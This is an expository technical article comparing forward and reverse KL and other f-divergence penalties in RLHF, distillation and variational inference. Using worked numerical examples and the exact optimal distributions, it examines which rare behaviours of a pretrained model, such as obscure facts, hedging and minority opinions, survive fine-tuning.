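# What mode-seeking and mass-covering regularizers preserve from a pretrained model

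## Penalties toward the base model and the two directions of KL

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Pretraining on a large body of text sets these probabilities, and fine-tuning changes them. In one common kind of fine-tuning, developers score the model's replies with a reward, a number that is higher for better replies, and adjust the model to raise its average reward. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for how far the model has drifted from the one they started with.

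That penalty is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Most work uses one of the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Reverse KL is often described as mode-seeking because it tends to concentrate a model on some of a distribution's peaks and drop the rest. Forward KL is often described as mass-covering, meaning it tends to keep probability wherever the other distribution has it. If these descriptions hold for fine-tuning, the choice of direction could determine whether a model keeps its less common behaviours, such as knowledge of obscure facts, expressions of doubt and opinions that few people hold.

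### The objective

The base model, written π_ref, is the model before the fine-tuning step, and the tuned model, written π, is the one in training. Papers also call them the reference model and the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reference model is most often one that has already learned to follow instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. A penalty toward such a model cannot preserve behaviours that earlier training removed.

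Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, write the objective in a form that leaves the divergence open:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the tuned model generates, r is the reward and D is the divergence. The penalty strength β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given amount of drift.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the optimal model is degenerate, because average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring reply, or on the few replies that tie for best. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this, because nothing else in the objective favors a spread of replies.

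Lambert describes reverse KL as the most popular penalty in RLHF as of 2026. Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the book, lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them, along with TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax developers found that a small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its coefficient, β, to zero. The direction of KL doesn't matter for models trained without the penalty, and anything they keep from the base model is kept for other reasons.

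### Reverse and forward KL

The two directions differ in which model's replies they average over:

reverse KL = KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

forward KL = KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(y) ln[π_ref(y) / π(y)]

The two penalised objectives in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) differ only in the order of the KL arguments. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL discourages replies that are unlikely under the base model, while forward KL penalises the tuned model for giving too little probability to replies that the base model supports.

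A small example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that a base model answers some question one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, and that after fine-tuning the rare answer appears only 0.1% of the time. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats:

reverse KL = 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.1) ≈ 0.104 − 0.005 ≈ 0.10

forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ −0.094 + 0.461 ≈ 0.37

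If the rare answer's probability falls further, to one in a million, reverse KL barely changes, because it approaches a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. Forward KL reaches 1.06 nats at that point and grows without bound, adding about 0.23 nats with every further tenfold drop.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), traces this to the individual terms of the sums. An outcome to which the tuned model gives zero probability contributes nothing to reverse KL, but its term in forward KL is infinite. The paper's conclusion that under reverse KL a model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty" is too strong, because the freed probability moves to other outcomes and increases their terms. Deleting a behaviour of probability p and scaling up everything else in proportion gives a reverse KL of −ln(1−p) nats. That is 0.69 for a behaviour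 that makes up half of the base model's replies, 0.105 for a tenth, and 0.001 for one in a thousand. In the example, losing the common answer and collapsing onto the rare one would give 2.3 nats.

Reverse KL therefore penalizes the loss of a rare behaviour only slightly, although the reward at stake is small too. If a behaviour with probability p scores g less than everything else, deleting it raises the average reward by p·g and adds a penalty of roughly β·p. Because p nearly cancels, deleting the behaviour beats leaving it alone once g is a little larger than β, and this threshold is about the same for a one-in-ten behaviour as for a one-in-a-thousand one. The small penalty probably matters more for losses that the reward does not encourage, such as a rare answer that fades because training on other prompts happened to make it less likely. A penalty of a thousandth of a nat does very little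 to prevent that drift.

Forward KL protects rare behaviours only weakly, because it weights each outcome by the base model's probability. If a behaviour with a base probability of 0.1% becomes a hundred times rarer, forward KL rises by 0.0036 nats and reverse KL by 0.0009. The ratio is about four to one, much as in the 90/10 example, but both amounts are tiny. A behaviour with a base probability of 1% can fall to one in a million at a forward KL of 0.08 nats, which is less than the reverse KL in that example. The penalty would become infinite if the probability fell to zero, but standard language models never give a reply a probability of exactly zero.

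*TMPO* also offers a numerical guarantee based on Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. If the forward KL is below δ, the probability of every outcome under one distribution is within √(δ/2) of its probability under the other. This is of little use for rare behaviours. At δ = 0.1 it permits an error of 0.22, more than twice the probability of the rare answer. The inequality also holds for reverse KL, so it gives no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

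Reverse KL penalizes additions much more heavily than forward KL does. Suppose training raises the probability of a nonsense string that the reward model wrongly scores highly from 0.1% in the base model to 50%. Reverse KL is then 2.8 nats, while forward KL is only 0.69. Lambert describes the penalty as meant to be large when the new model puts substantial probability where the base model puts little. Developers adopted it mainly to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward, not to preserve rare behaviours.

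### Other divergences, and conflicting labels

Both directions belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member averages a function of the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the base model's replies:

D_f = Σ π_ref(y) f(u)

The function f, called the generator, must be convex and equal zero at u = 1, so that two identical models have a divergence of zero. The table lists the generators that Wang and colleagues use and the divergence each gives in the 90/10 example, first when the rare answer's probability has fallen to 0.1% and then when it has fallen to zero.

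| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Rare answer at 0.1% | Rare answer gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u ln u | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Forward KL | −ln u | 0.367 | no limit |
| Jensen–Shannon | u ln u − (u+1) ln((u+1)/2) | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Chi-squared | (u−1)² | 0.109 | 0.111 |
| α family, at α = ½ | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | 0.167 | 0.205 |

The sizes in different rows are not directly comparable, since doubling a generator has the same effect as doubling β. The last column still separates forward KL from the others, because only forward KL has an unbounded penalty for deletion. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups Jensen–Shannon with forward KL as mass-covering, but Jensen–Shannon is closer to reverse KL by this test.

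The α family runs continuously from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005), a paper on approximate inference that predates large language models, gives the direct penalty for excluding an outcome of probability p as p/(1−α). This penalty is p at α = 0 and 2p at α = 0.5, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1. Minka calls divergences with α below 1 "exclusive" and the rest "inclusive". Those names describe how a simple distribution approximates a complicated one, and the terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from the same setting.

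Papers label the two directions of KL differently, sometimes reversing them. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) lists u ln u as the generator of reverse KL, as do Wang and colleagues. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) calls the same generator "KL" and calls −ln u "Reverse KL". *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (2018) inverts the ratio, averaging f(q/p) over P, while the other papers average f(p/q) over Q. Go and colleagues convert between the two directions by replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t), which swaps the distributions and turns −ln t into t ln t.

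Minka warned in 2005 that "different authors use the α parameter in different ways," and they still do. *APO* (2025) puts forward KL at α = 1, as do Wang and colleagues. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) puts forward KL at α = 0 and reverse KL at α = 1. *AMiD* (2025) follows an older convention that puts the two directions at −1 and 1. Scales can also differ between divergences with the same name. Li and colleagues halve the Jensen–Shannon generator, so a β of 0.1 in their formula is equivalent to 0.05 in that of Wang and colleagues. A claim that "larger α preserves diversity" can be interpreted only after checking the formula.

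### A penalty is not a fit

Researchers use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" both for the penalty that ties a tuned model to its base and for the divergence that training minimizes to fit a model to something else, such as a dataset. This double use also causes confusion when interpreting experiments.

Ordinary RLHF involves two reverse KL divergences, one to the base model and one to a target distribution, which is what the tuned model would become if training were perfect. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the reward minus a reverse KL penalty toward the base model is mathematically the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target. They state explicitly that this second divergence is not the penalty term. In Go and colleagues' framework, a developer first chooses a target and then, as a separate decision, a divergence for approximating it. If the model can represent the target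 exactly, every divergence has the same optimum, and the choice of divergence affects only how easily training reaches it. If it cannot, the choice also affects which approximation training produces.

The direction of the penalty helps define the target at the earlier step. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the familiar intuition about mode-seeking and mass-covering KL does not necessarily transfer to penalised reinforcement learning. In their analysis, the number of modes the target covers depends mainly on the penalty strength and on how the rewards compare with the base model's probabilities.

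Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example replies, is the case most likely to mislead. Lambert derives the connection in two lines. The forward KL from the data to the model is

KL(data‖π) = E[ln data(y)] − E[ln π(y)]

with both averages taken over the dataset. The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is the SFT loss. So SFT does minimise a forward KL, but toward the new data. The base model appears nowhere in the formula.

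In the 90/10 example, if developers fine-tune on a dataset that contains only the common answer, the forward KL to the data is lowest when the model gives the rare answer a probability of zero. A forward KL penalty toward the base model would be infinite in that case. An experiment in which SFT erases old skills is therefore not evidence against forward KL penalties, and the success of such a penalty would not show that SFT is safe.

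Fitting the tuned model by SFT to the base model's own replies is the same, up to a constant, as applying a forward KL penalty toward the base. Li and colleagues build their method on this. Before training, they sample and store replies from the base model, then use them during training as what they call a rehearsal mechanism. They include only questions that the base model answers almost perfectly, and keep a question only if one further sampled reply is correct. Their penalty thus protects the base model's reliable successes but does not cover questions that it usually got wrong and occasionally got right.

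Lambert recounts that the training objective for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, included an extra term that rewarded the model for assigning high probability to documents from a pretraining corpus. This term is a forward KL toward the kind of text a base model learns from, and it can counter forgetting without using the base model's outputs.

### What it means for a behaviour to survive

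A behaviour usually appears in many different replies, and it survives tuning if their total probability stays about the same. KL instead compares the probabilities of individual replies. A model that learns to open every answer with a new phrase can move far from its base in KL while keeping every fact and opinion, so a large KL does not by itself show that anything of value was lost. A small KL does not guarantee that everything of value was kept either, because the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, which may include few or no prompts about obscure facts or contested opinions.

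The relevant measure of rare knowledge is the probability that a model gives the correct answer to a question about something the training text seldom mentions. Suppose that the 10% answer in the example is correct. A test that accepts only the model's most likely answer would mark both models wrong and miss the change. With ten sampled answers, the base model produces the correct one at least once 65% of the time, and the tuned model 1% of the time. Lambert describes scoring both by sampling replies and by reading off the probabilities of the possible answers. Detecting the change requires either measuring the correct answer's probability or drawing many samples. Even when that probability is low, the answer may still be stored in the model's weights, since another prompt or further training might bring it back.

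A model can hedge verbally, by putting probability on replies such as "I'm not sure" when doubt is warranted, or implicitly, by spreading probability across different answers. For the implicit form, Wang and colleagues define the model's confidence in a sampled answer as the probability that the model gives it, and measure calibration by the average gap between that confidence and the share of such answers that are correct. If the common answer is right on 90% of questions like the one in the example, the base model is perfectly calibrated. The tuned model gives that answer 99.9% of the time, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Preserving the base model's spread is not always desirable, because if fine-tuning has made the model more accurate, its earlier level of doubt is now too high.

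On questions where people disagree, a minority viewpoint survives if the model still gives some probability to positions that few people hold. Wang and colleagues motivate their work partly with a finding by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) that RLHF-tuned models express a limited range of political views. The rare-answer example applies directly to opinions, but the base model is a weaker standard for them than for facts. Its probabilities reflect its training text, so a tuned model could preserve them exactly and still misrepresent how common an opinion is among people.

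## Approximate inference: when each direction drops or covers modes

The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" arose in variational inference, which approximates probability distributions that are too complicated to use directly. A typical target is a Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each value of an unknown quantity given the data. The analyst chooses a family of simpler distributions, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member q with the smallest divergence from the target p. Here reverse KL is KL(q‖p) and forward KL is KL(p‖q), where q corresponds to the tuned model and p to the base model.

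Most variational inference uses reverse KL because it averages over q, which is easy to sample from, and requires knowing p only up to a constant factor. Forward KL averages over p. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) point out in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* that p is hard to sample from in these problems, since otherwise the approximation would be unnecessary.

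### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

Suppose p is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3, and q must be a single Gaussian. The table compares two candidates for q, in nats.

| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| On the right-hand peak (mean 3, variance 1) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Across both peaks (mean 0, variance 10) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Forward KL averages log(p/q) over draws from p, half of which come from the left-hand peak. If q sits on the right-hand peak, it has almost no density at the left-hand one, and log(p/q) is about 17 nats for a typical draw from the left. The divergence falls as q widens and moves toward the middle, and it is lowest when q has the same mean and variance as p, which here are 0 and 10. This fit covers both peaks, but its density is highest at 0, where p has almost none and q's density is nearly 30 times as high.

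Reverse KL averages ln(q/p) over draws from q. A q on the right-hand peak produces almost no draws near the left-hand one, so missing that peak adds to the reverse KL only because q is twice as high as p on the peak it covers. The result is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the same as for deleting a behaviour that makes up half of a base model's replies. A q that spans both peaks produces many draws in the valley between them, where p is tiny and ln(q/p) is large. Even the best Gaussian centred on the valley has a reverse KL of about 0.84 nats, so the one-peak fit is better. Fitting the left-hand peak gives the same reverse KL as fitting the right-hand one, so the starting point decides which peak q ends up on.

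This result depends on the valley between the two peaks. A single Gaussian q cannot cover both peaks without also covering the valley. KL(q‖p) heavily penalises q for putting mass in the valley, while KL(p‖q) heavily penalises it for missing a peak. If q could also have two peaks, it could match p exactly and both divergences would be zero.

### Understated uncertainty

Reverse KL can also give misleading results when p has only one peak. Take two variables x and y that follow a joint Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let q treat them as independent. Up to a constant,

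−ln p(x, y) = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.38

Minka gives the solution for each direction. Under forward KL, each part of q matches the distribution of its own variable, so both variances are 1. Under reverse KL, the part for x comes from averaging ln p over the fitted distribution of y and then exponentiating. Because y has mean zero, the xy term disappears, and the y² term becomes a constant. The average is therefore −x²/0.38 plus a constant, and exponentiating it gives a Gaussian with variance 0.19, which is the variance of x when y is known.

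A nominal 95% interval for x from the reverse KL fit would contain the true value only 61% of the time. The forward KL fit matches the distribution of each variable but misses the correlation between them. The variance of x − y is 0.2 under p, because x and y are strongly correlated, but 2 under the forward KL fit.

### Minka's α family

Minka fits one Gaussian to a distribution with a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one, varying α from below reverse KL (α = 0) to above forward KL (α = 1). As α increases, the fit changes smoothly from covering one peak to covering both, changing most around α = 0.5. At very negative α, it covers the peak with the most total probability, which need not be the tallest.

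Divergences with α ≤ 0 are "zero-forcing", meaning q must be zero wherever p is. They avoid false positives but leave out parts of p. When α ≥ 1, q must be positive wherever p is. Between 0 and 1 neither condition applies, and the fit can represent several modes but omits those far from the bulk of the probability.

Minka adds that if p consists of 100 identical Gaussians in a row that form a plateau, the best zero-forcing fit is only as wide as one of them. This is true at strongly negative α but not for reverse KL, which favours a wider fit because the plateau has no low-density gaps to avoid. With peaks one standard deviation apart, a fit as wide as one Gaussian has a reverse KL of about 3.2 nats, while one 17 times as wide has about 0.4.

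Another of Minka's examples is closer to language because its outcomes are discrete. Two binary variables are always equal, with probability 1/4 that both are 0 and 3/4 that both are 1. The approximation again treats them as independent. Forward KL gives each variable the right frequencies but puts three-eighths of the probability on pairs that cannot occur. Every α up to 1/2, including reverse KL, puts all the probability on the pair (1, 1), so the less common pair (0, 0) gets none.

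Minka concludes that none of these approximations is inherently superior, because each preserves a different property of p. If the approximating family fits p well, all the divergences give similar results. If it fits poorly, an exclusive divergence is safer, because the algorithms for inclusive ones probably won't converge. In between, the best choice depends on what the approximation is for. On a mock classification task with 210 random two-peaked distributions, α = 1 gave the most accurate predictions, since exclusive fits tended to put all their probability on one side of the boundary. Exclusive divergences do better when the peaks are equivalent versions of the same solution, as happens in models whose components can swap labels, because covering the duplicates gains nothing.

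### Estimating forward KL in high dimensions

Forward KL looks attractive in the textbook pictures, which have one or two dimensions. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, examined what happens as the number of dimensions grows. An analyst who cannot sample from p has to estimate forward KL by sampling from q and weighting each draw by w = p/q. If q misses part of p, nearly all draws have small weights and a very few have enormous ones. The true average depends on those few, so most estimates are much too low. Reverse KL depends on ln w, which varies far less.

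Dhaka and colleagues describe the weights by a tail index k, which is larger when extreme weights matter more. The number of draws needed is proportional to exp(k/(1−k)²). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 2,400 draws at k = 0.7 and nearly 500 million at k = 0.8. Dhaka and colleagues treat k = 0.7 as the practical limit.

Their first test fitted independent Gaussians to correlated ones in up to 50 dimensions. They minimised the exact formulas, so sampling noise could not affect the fits. The error in estimating forward KL still rose steeply with dimension, while the error for reverse KL stayed fairly stable. Their second test used a regression model with 2 to 50 unknowns. They gave forward KL 200 draws per step, against 10 for reverse KL, and started it from the reverse KL solution. Even so, when they combined forward KL with normalizing flows, a flexible family built from neural networks,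 for most step sizes training converged only in two dimensions.

On all six standard statistical models tested, reverse KL predicted held-out data better than forward KL. The gap was small for a model with 7 unknowns (log-likelihoods of −34.3 for reverse KL and −35.2 for forward KL) and much larger for one with 26 (−2.6 and −3,197). Dhaka and colleagues recommend reverse KL for all but easy, low-dimensional problems, although forward KL estimated some means and variances better in low dimensions. They did not test neural language models.

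Training can still fail when the gradient estimates are unbiased. In *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, Geffner and Domke (2020) fitted a Gaussian with adjustable widths to a standard Gaussian, so an exact fit was possible. At α = 0, training converged in about 30 steps in 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. At α = 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 in 128 dimensions, it made almost no progress in 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 draws per step. The gradient gives the direction in which training adjusts q, and they proved that in representative cases its signal-to-noise ratio shrinks exponentially with dimension for any α other than 0. In their simplest case, the weight is a product of one ratio per dimension, so the noise multiplies as dimensions are added.

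Biased estimates are often more stable, but they can change the objective without the analyst noticing. In *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021), Geffner and Domke found that biased methods gave solutions close to the reverse KL optimum, whichever divergence the analyst chose. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, describe a similar failure in a popular forward KL method, whose fits become highly concentrated. They obtained more accurate fits with samplers that move gradually from an easy distribution to the target. The problem therefore comes partly from the estimator as well as the divergence.

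A forward KL penalty toward a base model avoids most of this problem. Developers can sample from the base model and compute its probabilities, so they can average over its replies without importance weights. The problem returns if they estimate the penalty from the tuned model's replies.

### Flexible families

A language model is much more flexible than a Gaussian. At each step it assigns every token (a word or part of a word) its own probability, so it can have any number of peaks with nothing between them. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the two-peak demonstration with a categorical distribution, which has an adjustable probability for every outcome. The Gaussian behaved as textbooks describe, but the categorical distribution recovered both peaks under either direction within 400 steps.

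In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) make the same case for distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". They argue that the usual contrast between the two directions requires continuous distributions and a student with a single peak. Minka's binary example shows that continuity is unnecessary, since a mode disappears there although every outcome is discrete. The contrast depends instead on whether the approximating family can match the target.

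Wu and colleagues derive the gradient for the score that a model assigns to outcome j before converting scores into probabilities:

forward KL: q_j − p_j

reverse KL: q_j [ln(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p)]

Each gradient is zero for every outcome only when q equals p, so no solution that drops a mode is a true stopping point. But training can be slow to restore a mode, especially under reverse KL. If the target gives a rare answer 10% and the model gives it 0.1%, the gradient's size is 0.099 under forward KL and 0.0047 under reverse KL, about 20 times smaller. If the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the forward KL gradient is still 0.1, but the reverse KL gradient is about 0.00001. If the model instead gives 10% to an answer that should have 0.1%, the gradient is larger under reverse KL, at 0.42, than under forward KL, at 0.099.

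In Wu and colleagues' toy experiments, students trained with either direction of KL matched the teacher after 200 to 250 passes over the data. Early in training, forward KL fitted the most probable outcomes better, and reverse KL fitted the least probable ones better. Reverse KL probably had this early advantage because the student began with too much probability on rare outcomes, which reverse KL corrects quickly, so the result need not contradict the idea that reverse KL neglects them.

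Their experiments with real models used only 10 or 20 passes. The two directions differed by at most about two points on a score of word overlap with reference answers, and neither scored higher in every comparison. The score does not measure whether a student kept the teacher's rarer answers.

### Limited capacity and training

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that this equivalence assumes enough capacity and exact optimisation, which distillation rarely has. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) tested the capacity assumption with a small model of next-token prediction. The model can produce any reasonable distribution over 64 tokens for one context, but it uses the same weights for all contexts. The student matched the teacher under either direction when there were few contexts,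 but when there were many it could not fit them all, and the choice of divergence began to matter.

They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely. For a student trained to convergence with forward KL, they proved that

average student entropy = average teacher entropy + remaining forward KL

A student that cannot match its teacher is therefore less certain than the teacher on average. Under reverse KL, the toy student was usually more certain than the teacher, but it became less certain when the task was hard enough or the teacher's distributions were flat enough. So reverse KL does not always concentrate probability, even with a restricted family.

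Zucchet and Linderman also distilled each of three larger Qwen3 models into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher, whether the training text came from the teacher or the student. The source of the text affected entropy two to three times less than the direction of KL did. This is good evidence that the two directions also differ in spread for language models, though each result comes from a single run. It is weaker evidence about dropped modes, because entropy also falls when a model keeps every answer but puts more probability on the most common ones.

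Other distillation results are harder to interpret. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student distilled from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 under forward KL and 2.70 under reverse KL. Cross-entropy on data is a forward KL up to a constant, so the measure favours the student trained with forward KL. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that reverse KL did better at the standard temperature and forward KL did better at higher temperatures, which flatten the distributions during training. The ranking of the two directions may therefore depend on temperature, which many comparisons leave out.

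Training may not match the target even when the model has enough capacity to do so. Soletskyi and colleagues used reverse KL to fit two Gaussians to a target made of two Gaussians. Sometimes one component's weight shrank to zero, and sometimes both components moved to the same peak. When they fixed the weights at their correct values, collapse was possible only above a critical separation, and whether it happened then depended on the starting positions. A normalizing flow found both peaks when each was 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint but lost one at 3.1. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) reports that starting with a flattened target and gradually sharpening it reduces collapse. The final objective is the same, so the path training takes affects which modes the model keeps.

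### From fitting to fine-tuning

Unlike the models in these experiments, a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the base model, so it can represent the base and is missing none of its modes. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the gradients of the two directions agree to first order when the distributions are close. For a given β, the direction of the penalty should therefore make almost no difference early in fine-tuning. It begins to matter once the reward, or a side effect of training on other prompts, has moved the model some distance from the base.

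A large model can resemble a restricted family because its weights are shared across all prompts, so it may be unable to change the rewarded behaviours without changing others. A reverse KL penalty estimated from the tuned model's own replies also gives no direct signal about replies that are never sampled, and a reply with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only about 6% of batches of 64.

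GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. In their main comparison, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually the one that the base model already favoured. The model could represent both answers, and equal rewards leave their relative probabilities unchanged in the target distribution, so training evidently eliminated an answer that the objective did not require it to drop.

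The evidence from approximate inference suggests that once a behaviour has become rare, a reverse KL penalty will do little to bring it back, and a forward KL penalty with samples from the base model will do more. This evidence can't be used to predict which behaviours a reward will make rare, because only the number task includes a reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of reward minus a forward KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed distribution, so fine-tuning with that penalty won't necessarily show the mass-covering behaviour of the Gaussian example.

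## Exact solutions: what the optimal tuned model keeps

For the common divergences, a few lines of algebra give the exact distribution that perfect training would produce. The algebra involves no neural network or sampling, so if this distribution lacks a behaviour, the cause is the objective rather than a training error.

### Deriving the optimum

Suppose a model can represent any probability distribution over replies to each prompt. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes in its proof for reverse KL. The formulas below therefore omit the prompt, and R(y) is the reward of reply y.

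For reverse KL, the solution is

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute G into the objective, which becomes

E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖G)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals G.

Other f-divergences need a different argument. Moving a little probability to reply y changes the average reward at the rate R(y) and the penalty at the rate β f′(u), where f′ is the slope of the generator and u = π(y)/π_ref(y). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every reply that keeps any probability. Otherwise, moving probability from one reply to another would improve the objective. So

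R(y) − β f′(u) = λ, which gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((R(y) − λ)/β)

with one constant λ for each prompt. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves this solution unchanged, since λ rises by the same amount. Only the reward gaps between replies to the same prompt matter.

The slope for forward KL is −1/u, so its solution is

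G(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is the same constant, and it must be larger than the highest reward. The sum of the probabilities keeps rising as Λ approaches the highest reward and falls toward zero as Λ grows, so exactly one value of Λ makes them sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues derive both solutions and stress that they belong to different families of distributions.

Wang and colleagues first give a shorter general formula, π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹(R(y)/β) / Z, in which the constant Z divides the result. This is correct for reverse KL, because adding a constant inside an exponential is the same as multiplying outside it. For forward KL with positive rewards, it would make each probability proportional to π_ref/R, so a better reply would become less likely. Their main theorem correctly puts the constant inside (f′)⁻¹, and they invert it to obtain f-DPO, a loss for training on human preferences.

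### Answers with equal rewards

If two replies have the same reward, the general formula gives them the same u. Training therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for reverse KL at any penalty strength and note that it also holds for forward KL. The argument from u extends the result to every divergence with a smooth, strictly convex generator, except when the optimum gives both replies zero probability and their ratio is undefined.

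Suppose a base model answers a question wrongly 90% of the time, gives a common correct answer 9% of the time and gives a rare correct answer 1% of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL the optimal shares are 0.04% wrong, 90% common correct and 10% rare correct. Under forward KL they are 8.9%, 82% and 9.1%. In both cases the common correct answer remains nine times as likely as the rare one, and the rare one becomes about ten times as likely as it was.

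GX-Chen and colleagues treat the fixed ratio as a cause of mode collapse. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward reply has a high probability, and a nine-to-one split between equally good answers fails that test. They therefore propose MARA, a change to the rewards that makes all good replies equally likely in the target. For preservation, though, a fixed ratio is the best possible result, because the target keeps the base model's proportions exactly. It also means neither direction of KL can correct a base model that gives a good answer far too little probability.

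An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading out its probability, does change the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus of strength η to a reverse KL penalty of strength β raises the base probabilities to the power β/(β+η). If η equals β, a 90/10 split between equally rewarded answers becomes 75/25. The bonus also flattens the probabilities of all other outputs, including nonsense. A nonsense string a trillion times less likely than the best answer would become only a million times less likely if it received the same reward, and a language model can produce an enormous number of such strings.

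### When one answer scores lower

Now take the 90/10 base model and give the common answer a reward of 1 and the rare answer 0.5, with β = 0.1.

The rare answer starts at one ninth of the common answer's probability. Under reverse KL, the reward gap multiplies that ratio by exp(−0.5/0.1), or about 0.0067, which reduces it to 0.00075. The rare answer therefore keeps a probability of about 0.075%.

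Under forward KL, Λ has to satisfy

0.09/(Λ − 1) + 0.01/(Λ − 0.5) = 1

This is a quadratic equation, and its valid solution is Λ ≈ 1.0915. The rare answer's probability is 0.01/0.5915, or about 1.7%.

The chi-squared solution comes from Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (R(y) − λ)/(2β))

With λ ≈ 0.978, the common answer has probability one. For the rare answer, 1 + (R − λ)/(2β) is about −1.4, so its probability is exactly zero.

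The table gives the rare answer's optimal probability for the five divergences introduced earlier, with Wang and colleagues' generators. Its base probability is 0.1.

| Divergence | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.017 | 0.0020 |
| α family, at α = ½ | 0.0084 | 0.00015 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00075 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00036 | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0 |

If the two rewards were equal, every entry would be 0.1. The choice of divergence therefore matters only when the rewards differ, and it then has a very large effect on the probability of disfavoured answers, especially when β is small.

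The formulas imply that a reply scoring g below the best keeps at least exp(−g/β) of its base probability under reverse KL and at least β/(β+g) under forward KL. The second bound holds because Λ can never exceed the highest reward by more than β. Neither bound depends on how common the reply was in the base model. At β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, forward KL preserves at least a sixth of a behaviour's base probability, whether that was one in ten or one in a thousand.

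The exponential makes reverse KL very sensitive to small differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two replies multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Under forward KL, the lower-scoring reply would keep at least 1% of its base probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under reverse KL gives every option a non-zero probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the conclusion treats any non-zero probability as enough to rule out collapse, which is a very weak standard. An answer with a probability of 2 × 10⁻²³ would appear about once in 5 × 10²² samples.

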